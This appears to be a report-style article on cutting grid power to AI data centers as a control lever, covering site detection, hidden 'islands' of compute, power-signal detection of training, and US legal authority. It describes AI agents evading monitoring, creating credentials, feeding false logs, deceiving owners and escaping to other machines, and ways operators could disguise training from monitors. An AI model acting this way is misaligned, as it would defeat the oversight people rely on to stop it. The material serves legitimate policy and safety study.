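# Control of electricity supply as a lever over large-scale AI computation

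## How AI data centers get their electricity, and why that looks like an off switch

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest ones draw as much electricity as a big city. They usually take at least part of it from the public grid, through high-voltage connections that are easy to locate. A government, or a grid operator acting on its orders, could in principle cut those connections. Control of the electricity supply is therefore a possible lever over AI. It could be used to stop a particular system in an emergency or, more gradually, to limit the total amount of AI computation.

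Cutting the power looks like an off switch because a chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off, which takes energy. Without voltage it stops almost at once, and the working memory loses its contents soon after. No program, however intelligent, can run on an unpowered processor. Most other defenses are weaker against more capable opponents, who may find a bug in a firewall or persuade a guard to open a door. An open circuit has no software to exploit and nobody to persuade. Such a defense is intelligence-independent, meaning that it works by physical necessity, however capable the opponent is.

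Chips need electricity, but that guarantees only that an unpowered chip does not compute. Most of the difficulty is in cutting power to the right chips and keeping it off for long enough. Whether anyone can do that depends on switches, batteries, laws and people.

### Turing's remark and its later life

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the possibility that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He added that even then humans would "feel greatly humbled" as a species. Turing mentioned the power cut as a concession in a sentence about human pride and did not examine whether it would work. According to a 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog, the passage is partly satire, aimed at gloomy forecasts of machine intelligence. In another talk from the same period,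 Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage, which is hard to reconcile with a dependable off switch.

The idea has since become a stock reply to warnings about AI. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers roughly that question, which officials at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office had asked its writer. It lists six properties, including redundancy and speed, that can make a system hard to unplug. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024), a work on evolution and computing, calls the idea "wishful thinking" because anyone who turned off all the world's computers would probably be dead within a month. That objection applies to turning off everything. Cutting power to a few AI data centers is a much smaller step, though how much smaller depends on what else those buildings run.

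### From the power plant to the chip

Power plants feed a transmission grid, which carries electricity over long distances at high voltage. Power equals voltage times current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the wires lose less of it as heat. A data center of a few megawatts (MW) can draw power from local distribution lines at 34.5 or 13.2 kilovolts. A site that needs more than 100 MW should connect directly to the transmission grid, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage for such sites.

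The transmission line ends at a substation on or next to the site. The substation contains the site breaker, a switch that can interrupt a live circuit. A person can open the breaker by hand, a control room can open it remotely, and protective equipment can open it automatically when it detects a fault. Opening it is the closest equivalent to "pulling the plug" on the data center, although a large site often has more than one incoming line and so more than one breaker to open.

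Behind the breaker, transformers lower the voltage. The design in *Dynamic Modeling of Transmission Networks, Grid-Following Inverters, and UPS-Based AI Data Centers* (2026) uses two in series, the second of which delivers 480 volts. The supply then splits into three branches, which feed the computers, the motors of the cooling system, and everything else in the building. Only the computers' branch passes through the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, a bank of batteries with a converter on either side. The first converter turns the grid's alternating current into the direct current that batteries store, and the second turns it back. If the grid fails, the batteries power the computers for a few minutes, until backup generators start.

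The cooling system in this design has no battery backup, so a cut at the substation stops its motors immediately while the computers keep running on their batteries and producing heat. Unless the generators start, the computers will get hotter as the batteries drain.

From the UPS, the current runs through distribution units to the racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall that hold the chips. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional layout, in which fuses and small circuit breakers protect each rack, and power supplies inside it convert the alternating current to direct current at 48 volts. Further converters close to the chips then lower the voltage in two steps to a level a processor can use. That level is 0.8 to 1.2 volts, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings during AI training.

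*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole path as a cascade in which voltage falls and current rises. At 48 volts, a rack that draws 100 kilowatts (kW) needs more than 2,000 amperes, and the one-megawatt racks that companies are now preparing would need about 20,000. Currents this large are awkward to handle, so builders are moving to 800 volts inside the rack.

Anyone trying to stop the computers faces a trade-off over where in the cascade to cut the power. Opening the few switches at the top cuts off the whole site, but the batteries and generators further down can take over. Switches at the bottom, past the UPS, act almost directly on the machines. But a gigawatt (GW, 1,000 MW) of today's racks is nearly ten thousand cabinets, whoever opens the switches must be inside the building or able to operate its control system, and some racks have their own batteries.

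### How much power, and in how few places

The comparison with a city is accurate for the largest sites, and even a single AI chip with its cooling draws more power than an American home does on average. The standard rack from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, holds 72 of them and draws over 100 kW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company documents. That makes about 1.4 kW per chip, counting its share of the rest of the rack. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 percent on Epoch's usual assumptions. An American household uses around 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1.2 kW on average, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

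The figures for the three sites named below come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and date from November. They cover only the computing hardware, not the cooling.

| | Power | Roughly the same as |
|---|---|---|
| One AI chip with its cooling | 1.7–1.9 kW | One and a half US homes |
| One rack of 72 chips | Over 100 kW | 100 US homes |
| A site drawing 100 MW | 100 MW | 83,000 US homes |
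| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 824 MW | San Diego, which averages 800 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 946 MW | A little less than Seattle |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | Seattle, which averages 1 GW |

With cooling included, New Carlisle would need roughly 1,240 MW at full capacity, as much as a million American homes. These estimates are fairly loose. Epoch expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for New Carlisle means a range of 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. The estimates also measure how much power a site can draw, and sites don't necessarily run at full capacity all the time.

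The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 MW in 2028.

Concentration matters more to the off-switch idea than size does. Epoch's 86 tracked sites hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that fewer than ten regions will account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity that six leading technology firms' data centers use in 2030. Few other technologies of comparable importance depend on so few connections. But more than half of AI computing power is outside Epoch's tracked sites, some of it in sites below the list's threshold of roughly 100 MW.

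### Training, inference and weights

A power cut can interrupt training or inference, depending on what the computers are doing. Training produces a model. The computers process an enormous body of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Once training ends, the weights amount to a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Inference is running the model to answer a question or carry out a task.

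Ostrovsky puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and a typical reply at around 10<sup>14</sup>, so one run takes about as much computation as a trillion replies. To finish in reasonable time, a developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Developers have therefore wanted the chips close together, drawing on one very large power supply. However, training may have to spread over several sites because a single data center cannot keep doubling in size, according to a report covered in Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially*.

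For inference, each copy of a model needs only enough chips to hold its weights and do the calculations for its own users, and it runs independently of other copies. It can also be far from its users, because distance adds little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words. An operator can therefore spread inference across many smaller buildings, wherever there is spare power.

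Cutting off electricity is therefore more effective against training than against inference. Cutting power to one large site can halt a training run that nobody could easily move, whereas a finished model would lose only the copies running at that site, and the others would keep answering questions. The cut destroys nothing in either case, because drives retain the model's weights without electricity, and developers save a training run's progress at intervals, so it can resume from the last saved point when power returns.

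### Disconnection and shutdown

In this report, disconnection means opening the switch between a data center and the grid, and shutdown means that the computers have stopped. Disconnection often happens without shutdown, because the batteries and generators are there to keep the computers running.

On July 22, 2026, after a fault on a 230-kilovolt transmission line, many data centers in Northern Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world, switched themselves from the grid to their backup supplies. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) puts the drop in demand at roughly 3,000 MW, the average use of about two and a half million homes, and describes a rapid jump in frequency across the whole eastern grid of North America. The data centers still had power because their backup systems had taken over the supply, as their designers intended.

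If an official orders a cut and the site's demand falls to zero, that shows only that the site has stopped drawing power from the grid. The computers could be off or running on diesel generators. Confirming a shutdown takes other evidence, such as an inspection inside the building or the absence of heat from the cooling equipment.

### What has to be true for a cut to work

For a power cut to stop a particular AI system, and to be something a responsible authority could actually do, all of these conditions have to hold:

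1. The authority knows which data centers are running the system.
2. Someone has the legal power to order the cut, and gives the order in time.
3. Grid operators can drop a load of that size without blacking out other customers.
4. The batteries, generators and any power plant on the site run out, or someone turns them off too.
5. No copy of the system carries on at another site.
6. Everyone else who loses service can bear the loss for as long as the cut has to last.
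7. The AI system does not defeat any of the earlier steps.

If any condition fails, either the system keeps running or cutting the power becomes too harmful to carry through. Even if each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all seven would hold only 48 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the real odds, and they must vary widely between cases. A company that wants its own model stopped can identify the buildings and turn off the generators itself. But if a model's weights are already on a computer that nobody knows about, the first and fifth conditions have failed before anyone cuts the power.

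## Finding the computation that is to be cut off

Cutting off power requires a list of the electricity connections to disconnect. If the aim is to stop large-scale AI computation in general, much of that list already exists, but finding sites that their operators are hiding takes inspections and a lot of time. If the aim is to stop one particular model, even a complete list of the world's data centers may not help, because no one can tell which model is running in a building from its exterior or its electricity bill.

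### Large sites that operate openly

A site that draws tens of megawatts is hard to miss because nearly all its electricity turns into heat, and the machines that remove the heat stand outdoors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws about 10 MW. The site fits in a building of 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks odd. A program that sorts satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

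The power supply is visible too. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, want governments to halt work on superintelligent AI and have drafted a treaty to do so in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). In an appendix on locating chips, they point out that public satellite images already show the transmission lines that feed aluminum smelters, which need about as much power as a large data center. An operator could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would itself be visible from above.

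An authority can identify the line and switch that supply a site from its grid connection paperwork, but not from a satellite image. Anyone who wants a large grid connection has to apply for it and state where the site is, how much power it needs and when. Engineers at the utility or grid operator then work out whether the existing lines can carry the load. So at least one company knows the address and size of a large grid-connected site well before the first chip arrives, although developers also apply for connections to projects they never build. Once the site opens, the billing meter records how much power it draws.

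Utility records don't show what the electricity is used for. A steady 10 MW load could be a paper mill, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government's energy statisticians have counted 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW. An investigator therefore has to combine load data with building permits, company documents and images of cooling equipment, much as Epoch AI does for its list. If doubt remains, an inspector can visit the site. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that none had become a data center, which they expect anyone inside to recognize immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues more generally that physical access can often replace technical checks that don't exist yet.

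An operator could also hide extra chips inside a known site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists ways to do this, including secret rooms and racks of undeclared chips in ordinary server rooms, and suggests counting the chips and checking their serial numbers. Hidden chips are a serious problem for a treaty but a smaller one for a power cut, because opening the site's breakers disconnects them along with the rest.

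Sales records give a rough idea of how much computation has yet to be located. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would draw at least a gigawatt, which nobody could hide. They would be far less conspicuous if they were spread over thousands of ordinary buildings.

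### Sites too small to see from above

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, which list dozens of ways to monitor chips. They sorted the measures by purpose: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. Then they asked how well each would work as less computing power is needed to do harm. Finding undeclared chips fails first, because smaller sites are harder to distinguish from their surroundings.

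| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | What else draws a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus crypto mines, smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Up to 30,000 data centers, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
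| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

These estimates assume that the operator isn't trying to hide. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be hard to conceal.

The smaller the group of chips an authority worries about, the further down the table it has to search. The MIRI draft sets a very low limit, under which any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people would almost never exceed it by accident, but low enough that a developer could not easily assemble a forbidden training run from groups just under it. Such a group, with a few chips at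 one site working with others over the internet, is often called an island of compute. If a leading model can be trained across islands, the authority has to search for them too.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity data could reveal islands as small as 16 chips. An H100 server, including its processors, memory and fans, uses about 1 kW per chip in practice, so 16 chips use about 16 kW. Cooling adds about 60 percent, for a total of roughly 26 kW, as much as 20 average American homes use.

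That rules out hiding an island in a house. The transformer on a pole outside typically supplies several homes and is rated at 25 to 50 kilovolt-amperes (roughly the same as kilowatts here), so a single island would use half its capacity or overload it. The house would probably also need a second air conditioner, which would have to run even in winter.

Computation is easier to hide behind a business meter. The United States has about 21 million commercial and industrial meters, and Parshall narrows them down with two numbers that most of them already record. The first is the average load, which exceeds 25 kW in only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings. The second is the load factor, the average load divided by the highest load in the same period. Most businesses close at night, so a typical load factor is around 0.5. An island that trains day and night has a load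 factor close to 1.

Few ordinary buildings draw power that steadily. In a set of 796 measured buildings that average 50 kW or more, six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. The set consists mostly of university and public buildings, so the true share could be different. But if it held for all of the roughly 490,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 addresses to visit, which is manageable. An operator could run the island only during office hours to blend in, but would then need twice as many islands to do the same work.

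Parshall also tried to detect islands from further up the grid, by adding power recordings of real AI jobs to recordings of the supply at two California research campuses. Detection depended heavily on the wiring. Power lines usually carry three phases, and when the island drew from only one, its regular pulse was detectable in almost every hour. When the load was spread evenly over all three, the pulse mostly disappeared into the background. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The detector was set to allow about one a day on each feeder, a line that leaves a local substation, and the country has around 200,000 feeders, so monitoring them all would produce about six million false alarms a month. The slow readings from customers' own meters are more practical for a national search.

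### Islands behind another customer's meter

The screen for flat, heavy loads only works if the island has its own meter. An operator could instead pay a factory or a large office building to host it. Parshall calls such an island cloaked, and assumes that nobody would notice it if the host's average load were at least five times the island's. For 16 chips, the host would have to average at least about 128 kW, and the United States has roughly 235,000 such potential hosts. Inspectors can't tell from meter data which ones have an island, so they have to visit them at random.

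They don't need to visit many, provided the training run is large. Take a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about the size of a recent run for a leading model. To finish within two years it would need about 130 islands. Suppose inspectors visit a random fraction *p* of the hosts. Each island escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all 130 escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>130</sup>. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, that has to equal 0.05:

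*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/130</sup> ≈ 0.023

Visiting 2.3 percent of 235,000 hosts would mean about 5,350 visits, or fewer than 2,700 a year for two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

The two-year limit comes from the pace of progress. If a run takes much longer than that, a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. Parshall gets two years by assuming a treaty has already slowed progress a great deal. At today's pace, the longest run worth starting would last about four and a half months. A covert developer would then need more islands at once, and inspectors would have less time to find them.

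The same calculation gives very different answers for larger and smaller runs:

| Calculations in the training run | 16-chip islands needed | Inspections a year if every visit to the right host succeeds | If half of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |

The largest run is the easiest to detect. Spreading it out requires many hosts to keep it secret, and putting it all in one place concentrates its power use. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations would take about 20,000 H100s two years and draw 32 MW, as much as 26,000 homes, which is well within the range of satellite detection. Only about fifty industrial sites in the country use enough power to mask such a load, and they are refineries, steel mills and other plants that regulators already document closely.

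Random inspections work poorly at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. To find one of thirteen islands among 235,000 hosts, inspectors would have to visit a fifth of all the hosts, even if they knew they were looking for 16-chip islands. If they don't know the size, Parshall puts the number at about 40,000 inspections a year. The MIRI draft sets a stricter limit, banning training above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Two islands could do that much in two years, and by the same formula inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year to find one of them. That limit is well below what random inspections could realistically enforce, so the draft would have to rely on chip tracking and informers.

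Informers may be easier to find than the formula suggests. Parshall estimates that each island needs a technician's visit about once a year, and the electricians, internet providers and building staff at 130 sites might all notice something unusual.

A more basic problem for a power cut is that these numbers give only the chance of finding at least one island. That suits a treaty, because the likelihood of discovery is supposed to deter cheating, but stopping the run requires finding nearly all of the islands. The 5,350 visits that give a 95 percent chance of finding one would, on average, find three out of 130. Investigators would have to find the rest by following payments, chip purchases and internet traffic from the first discovery. The inspections would also take two years, which is too long in an emergency.

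The most important limit Parshall states is that the study excludes power produced off the grid. A 26 kW generator is not a large machine, and an island that runs on one never appears in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten regard off-grid power as a fairly straightforward way to hide at any scale, and think it may attract less suspicion as more data centers build their own plants. Such a site doesn't show up in the search and has no grid connection to cut. The operator still has to power it with fuel or sunlight around the clock for months, and somebody might notice that.

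Other assumptions also favor the inspectors. The main counts treat every island that makes up more than a fifth of its host's load as already caught. But a simple test that flagged customers whose monthly use jumped by 20 percent and stayed up missed 17 to 26 percent of these islands, which roughly doubles the number of hosts to search. If inspectors also overlook half the islands they visit, the workload is about four times the headline figure, or around 10,600 inspections a year for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The method also depends on honest meter data, so it suits a government searching its own territory much better than one checking on a rival.

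### What utilities have already found

Utilities have searched for hidden loads of about this size for years, mostly cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines, and Parshall has collected cases. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers with suspiciously high use. According to court filings, between 2014 and 2023 it lowered the threshold to 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kW. A 16-chip island draws seven times that. In Chelan County, Washington, where cheap hydropower attracted miners, the utility had identified 28 unauthorized mining operations by March 2018 and shut down 19. Malaysia's national utility found 14,489 premises mining on stolen power between 2020 and 2025.

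The largest search was in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Police seizure files suggest 20 to 40 kW per site, close to the load of a 16-chip island, and perhaps 4,000 sites. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and then built an energy balance. It measured the power flowing into each section of the grid at about 9,000 points, then subtracted what customers' meters recorded and the normal losses in the wires. Field crews went out to find who was using the remainder without paying. BC Hydro says theft fell by more than 80 percent. The energy balance explains little of that drop, because it only came into use in 2015, and theft had been falling since 2012 thanks to the smart meters and simpler analysis.

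The case shows that a utility can find thousands of loads the size of an island, but nearly all of them involved stolen power or a business run on a household account. An energy balance finds only electricity that nobody pays for, so it would miss an island that has its own business meter and pays its bill. A utility that looked could still identify that island by its flat load. Neither check would find an island that pays through a host's meter. The utilities' record is therefore good evidence that they can find islands with their own meters, but hardly any evidence that they can find islands cloaked by a host's meter.

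The Spanish utility Endesa carried out about 428,000 fraud inspections in 2024 and found 71,000 cases. Checking a meter is much quicker than searching a factory for a few racks of computers, but an organization that can check 428,000 meters a year could probably search a few thousand factories in the same time.

Finding hidden computation can be slow. In Dagestan, in southern Russia, engineers once cut the internet to two villages without warning and saw the electricity load drop by 3.2 MW, about as much as 900 cryptocurrency mining machines use. The drop showed that miners were there, but finding an individual operation in the region usually takes weeks or months. Mining also continued secretly in China after the government banned it.

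### Telling training from inference

Once an authority knows where the chips are, it can also use their power draw to tell what kind of work they are doing. In most large training runs, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls regularly. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the pattern to detect training.

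The beat drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheating processor or a congested network can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A test that looks for a fixed frequency detects 98 percent of runs if the beat never drifts, but only 23 percent once it drifts by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a frequency as it changes.

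The tracker works on five minutes of readings at a time. It divides them into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Then it looks for the best path through the frames, where a path is a choice of one frequency in each frame. A path gains points when its frequency stands out from the others in the same frame, and loses points each time it jumps to a different one. Training produces a strong frequency that changes slowly, so a path that follows it gains many points and loses few. The strong frequencies in inference are scattered, so a path that jumps between them loses most of the points it gains. If the best path's average score is above a threshold, the tracker reports training.

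In simulated data centers, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of training runs, using a threshold that inference alone would cross 1 percent of the time. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection drops to 33 percent. Ordinary business meters usually log one average every 15 minutes, so an inspector would have to install a special meter. One meter on the incoming supply is enough, and it does not connect to the chips.

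An operator who knows about the meter can try to disguise the beat. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of doing so, such as adding random pauses, running other work alongside the training, and keeping the chips busy between steps. They tested 46 combinations of method and strength, and in 43 of them the tracker still detected at least 95 percent of the five-minute recordings. Random pauses hid at most 24 percent of the recordings, and at that level training took about two and a half times as long.

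The only method that worked well was varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. In its strongest form, it hid 73 percent of the recordings without slowing the chips down. But the model learned less efficiently, so the operator needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. Hiding for a whole run is also much harder than hiding for five minutes. After a full day of readings, the tracker had detected 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. The 93 percent figure comes from a very small model and could be quite different for a leading one.

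How well this would work at a real data center is uncertain, because all the power data came from a simulation. The three real jobs Parshall used had a much slower beat, one every 10 to 16 seconds, which is outside the range the tracker searches. These were small jobs on 8 or 16 chips, and an inspector could widen the range, but they show that not every job has a beat of about one a second. Innocent work can also set off the tracker, because some kinds of inference run in regular batches and a chip's own power management can produce a slow rhythm.

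Batteries are a more serious obstacle. If they charge whenever the chips are exchanging results and discharge whenever the chips are calculating, the meter outside shows a flat line. Some operators may install them anyway, to protect the grid from swings in power demand. The inspector would then have to put a meter between the batteries and the chips, which would mean going inside the racks if the batteries are there.

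This is useful to an authority that wants to stop a training run, because it narrows the list of known sites to those that are training. It is much less useful against a finished model, because a site running one looks like any other site answering questions.

### Finding one particular model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can look up where every copy is, because the software that assigns work to machines keeps track of them. Everyone else has to trace the copies through a chain of companies, each of which has only part of the information.

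A building's address, owner and power supply can all be public without revealing whose computation runs inside it. The owner may be a colocation company, which rents space and power to firms that bring their own computers. One of those firms may be a cloud provider, which rents its chips by the hour to thousands of customers. One of those customers may be a software company that runs a model for customers of its own. The utility bills the building's owner, or whoever holds the account, and does not know who is using the computers. Koopmanschap and Barten note a similar gap in chip sales records, which can link most chips to an owner but do not show which building the chips are in.

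Cloud computing makes it harder to find where a computation is running. A customer typically asks for a certain number of chips in a certain region, and the provider's software picks the machines. If a machine fails, the software can restart the job on another, perhaps in a different building. So even if a grid operator is given the correct location, it may be out of date by the time the operator acts on it.

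The cloud provider knows which machines each account is using but often doesn't know what they are running, since customers pay for privacy and many encrypt their data. Anyone can rename a model's weights or alter them slightly, so searching for an exact copy may find nothing. If the weights are stolen, or an AI system is renting machines by itself, the account may not help either, because the name on it may be false or may belong to a reseller.

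Better records would help, but existing proposals focus more on inspections. Seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would send inspectors to data centers, while only two would make companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are. The MIRI draft would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips and later add tamper-resistant monitoring built into them. But that monitoring is meant to separate permitted work from forbidden work, and would not necessarily identify a particular model among thousands of permitted ones.

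An authority that can't get the records in time must either cut power to every site that might be running the model, which also stops everyone else's work there, or cut power only to the most likely sites and leave some copies running.

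## Deciding to cut the power, and who may lawfully order it

An authority that has found the right building still has to decide whether to cut its power, and then find a law that allows it. In the United States, finding the law is harder. Officials have several emergency powers over electricity, but lawmakers wrote nearly all of them to deal with shortages. Officials have used these powers on data centers only to move the sites onto their own generators, which keeps the computers running.

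### Five things to try first

Disconnecting a building stops the work of everyone who uses it, so it makes sense only when more precise measures have failed. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, lists the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation, with disconnection last.

| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail |
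|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Take it off the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
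| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to cut the site's internet connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, the colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI is using computers abroad |

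The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite tests suggesting that AI agents may be able to get around monitoring, and cases of agents obtaining and using credentials without their operators' knowledge. Companies are trying to strengthen these steps. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI system monitoring others. Such procedures would remove the wait for a human decision, but they would be only as reliable as the monitoring that triggers them.

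An operator who cooperates at step 4 can do more than a utility can at step 6. The operator can turn off one customer's racks, leave the rest of the building running, and stop the generators from starting. So the grid connection matters mainly when the operator can't or won't act.

The one obvious legal basis for step 5 is the Communications Act of 1934, but it is a poor fit. The act lets the president close facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war.

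### An agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues accept that if an AI were threatening civilization, officials might quickly set aside the legal obstacles to cutting its power. They are more interested in a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware, where the law still binds everyone and no developer can turn the software off.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the agent on leased capacity at a colocation data center. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so no complete list of its access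 exists. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. It also gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The first three steps have failed. The colocation operator could still turn off the right racks, but it would have to believe an outsider over a paying customer whose records look normal. If the operator guesses wrong, the customer can sue.

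Colgan and colleagues list four ways the earlier steps could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is operating on its own. The AI may be using the company's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues regard the combination as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange", because an AI trying to keep running would have reason to cause all four failures. It could deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown, and false monitoring data could keep them from noticing a problem. The four failures are therefore more likely to occur together than if they were independent accidents, which would coincide once in 10,000 cases if each had a 10 percent chance.

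The argument that the failures are linked is convincing, but it makes the scenario somewhat less plausible, because the agent has to be capable enough to deceive its owners for weeks but not capable enough to set itself up on other machines. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their case is strongest for an agent that needs hardware it cannot easily get elsewhere, or that has no access to its own weights.

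### Not knowing who is attacking

The people deciding whether to cut the power may not know that they are dealing with an AI. RAND, an American research organization, explored this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it described in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Participants played members of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, and had to respond to a major cyberattack without knowing who was behind it.

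The participants' options depended heavily on who was attacking. If a foreign government is responsible, the president might threaten retaliation and put forces on alert, but cutting power to an American data center does little good. If an AI has escaped human control, cutting the power may be urgent, and the same government could also be a victim whose help might be essential. The participants therefore wanted to identify the attacker before committing themselves, and the attack continued in the meantime. An exercise can't show how long real officials would take, but they would have the same reason to delay, and an AI could prolong the delay by leaving evidence that points to someone else.

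Waiting for certainty is not necessarily the right policy. Suppose a cut would cost a building's users an amount *C*, the AI would otherwise do harm *H*, and the cut has a chance *q* of stopping it. If *p* is the probability that the AI is both dangerous and in that building, the expected benefit exceeds the cost when

*p* > *C* / (*qH*)

If a cut costs $10 million, has an even chance of working and would prevent $200 million of harm, the threshold for acting is a 10 percent chance that the suspicion is right, so officials could reasonably act while thinking they were probably wrong. The calculation leaves out the chance that a mistaken cut warns the AI, and the chance that the public loses patience with officials who keep guessing wrong. It also assumes that officials may act on a 10 percent suspicion, which the law often doesn't allow.

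The attacker's identity matters for that reason too. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse by a person and from an ordinary malfunction, because in cases of misuse or malfunction the authorities can order an owner to act. Most emergency powers require a shortage, an enemy or a lawbreaker. In the colocation example, officials might have trouble showing that any of the three existed.

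### What American law allows

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI escaped control tomorrow and only a power cut could stop it, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail today, including inability to locate the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Backup power has already kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

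Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), an account of the white paper, says the gap exists because the drafters of electricity law did not foresee that an industrial site might need to be disconnected urgently, or that something happening by itself inside a computing facility could harm people thousands of miles away.

The table compares the main American powers with one from Britain and one from Japan.

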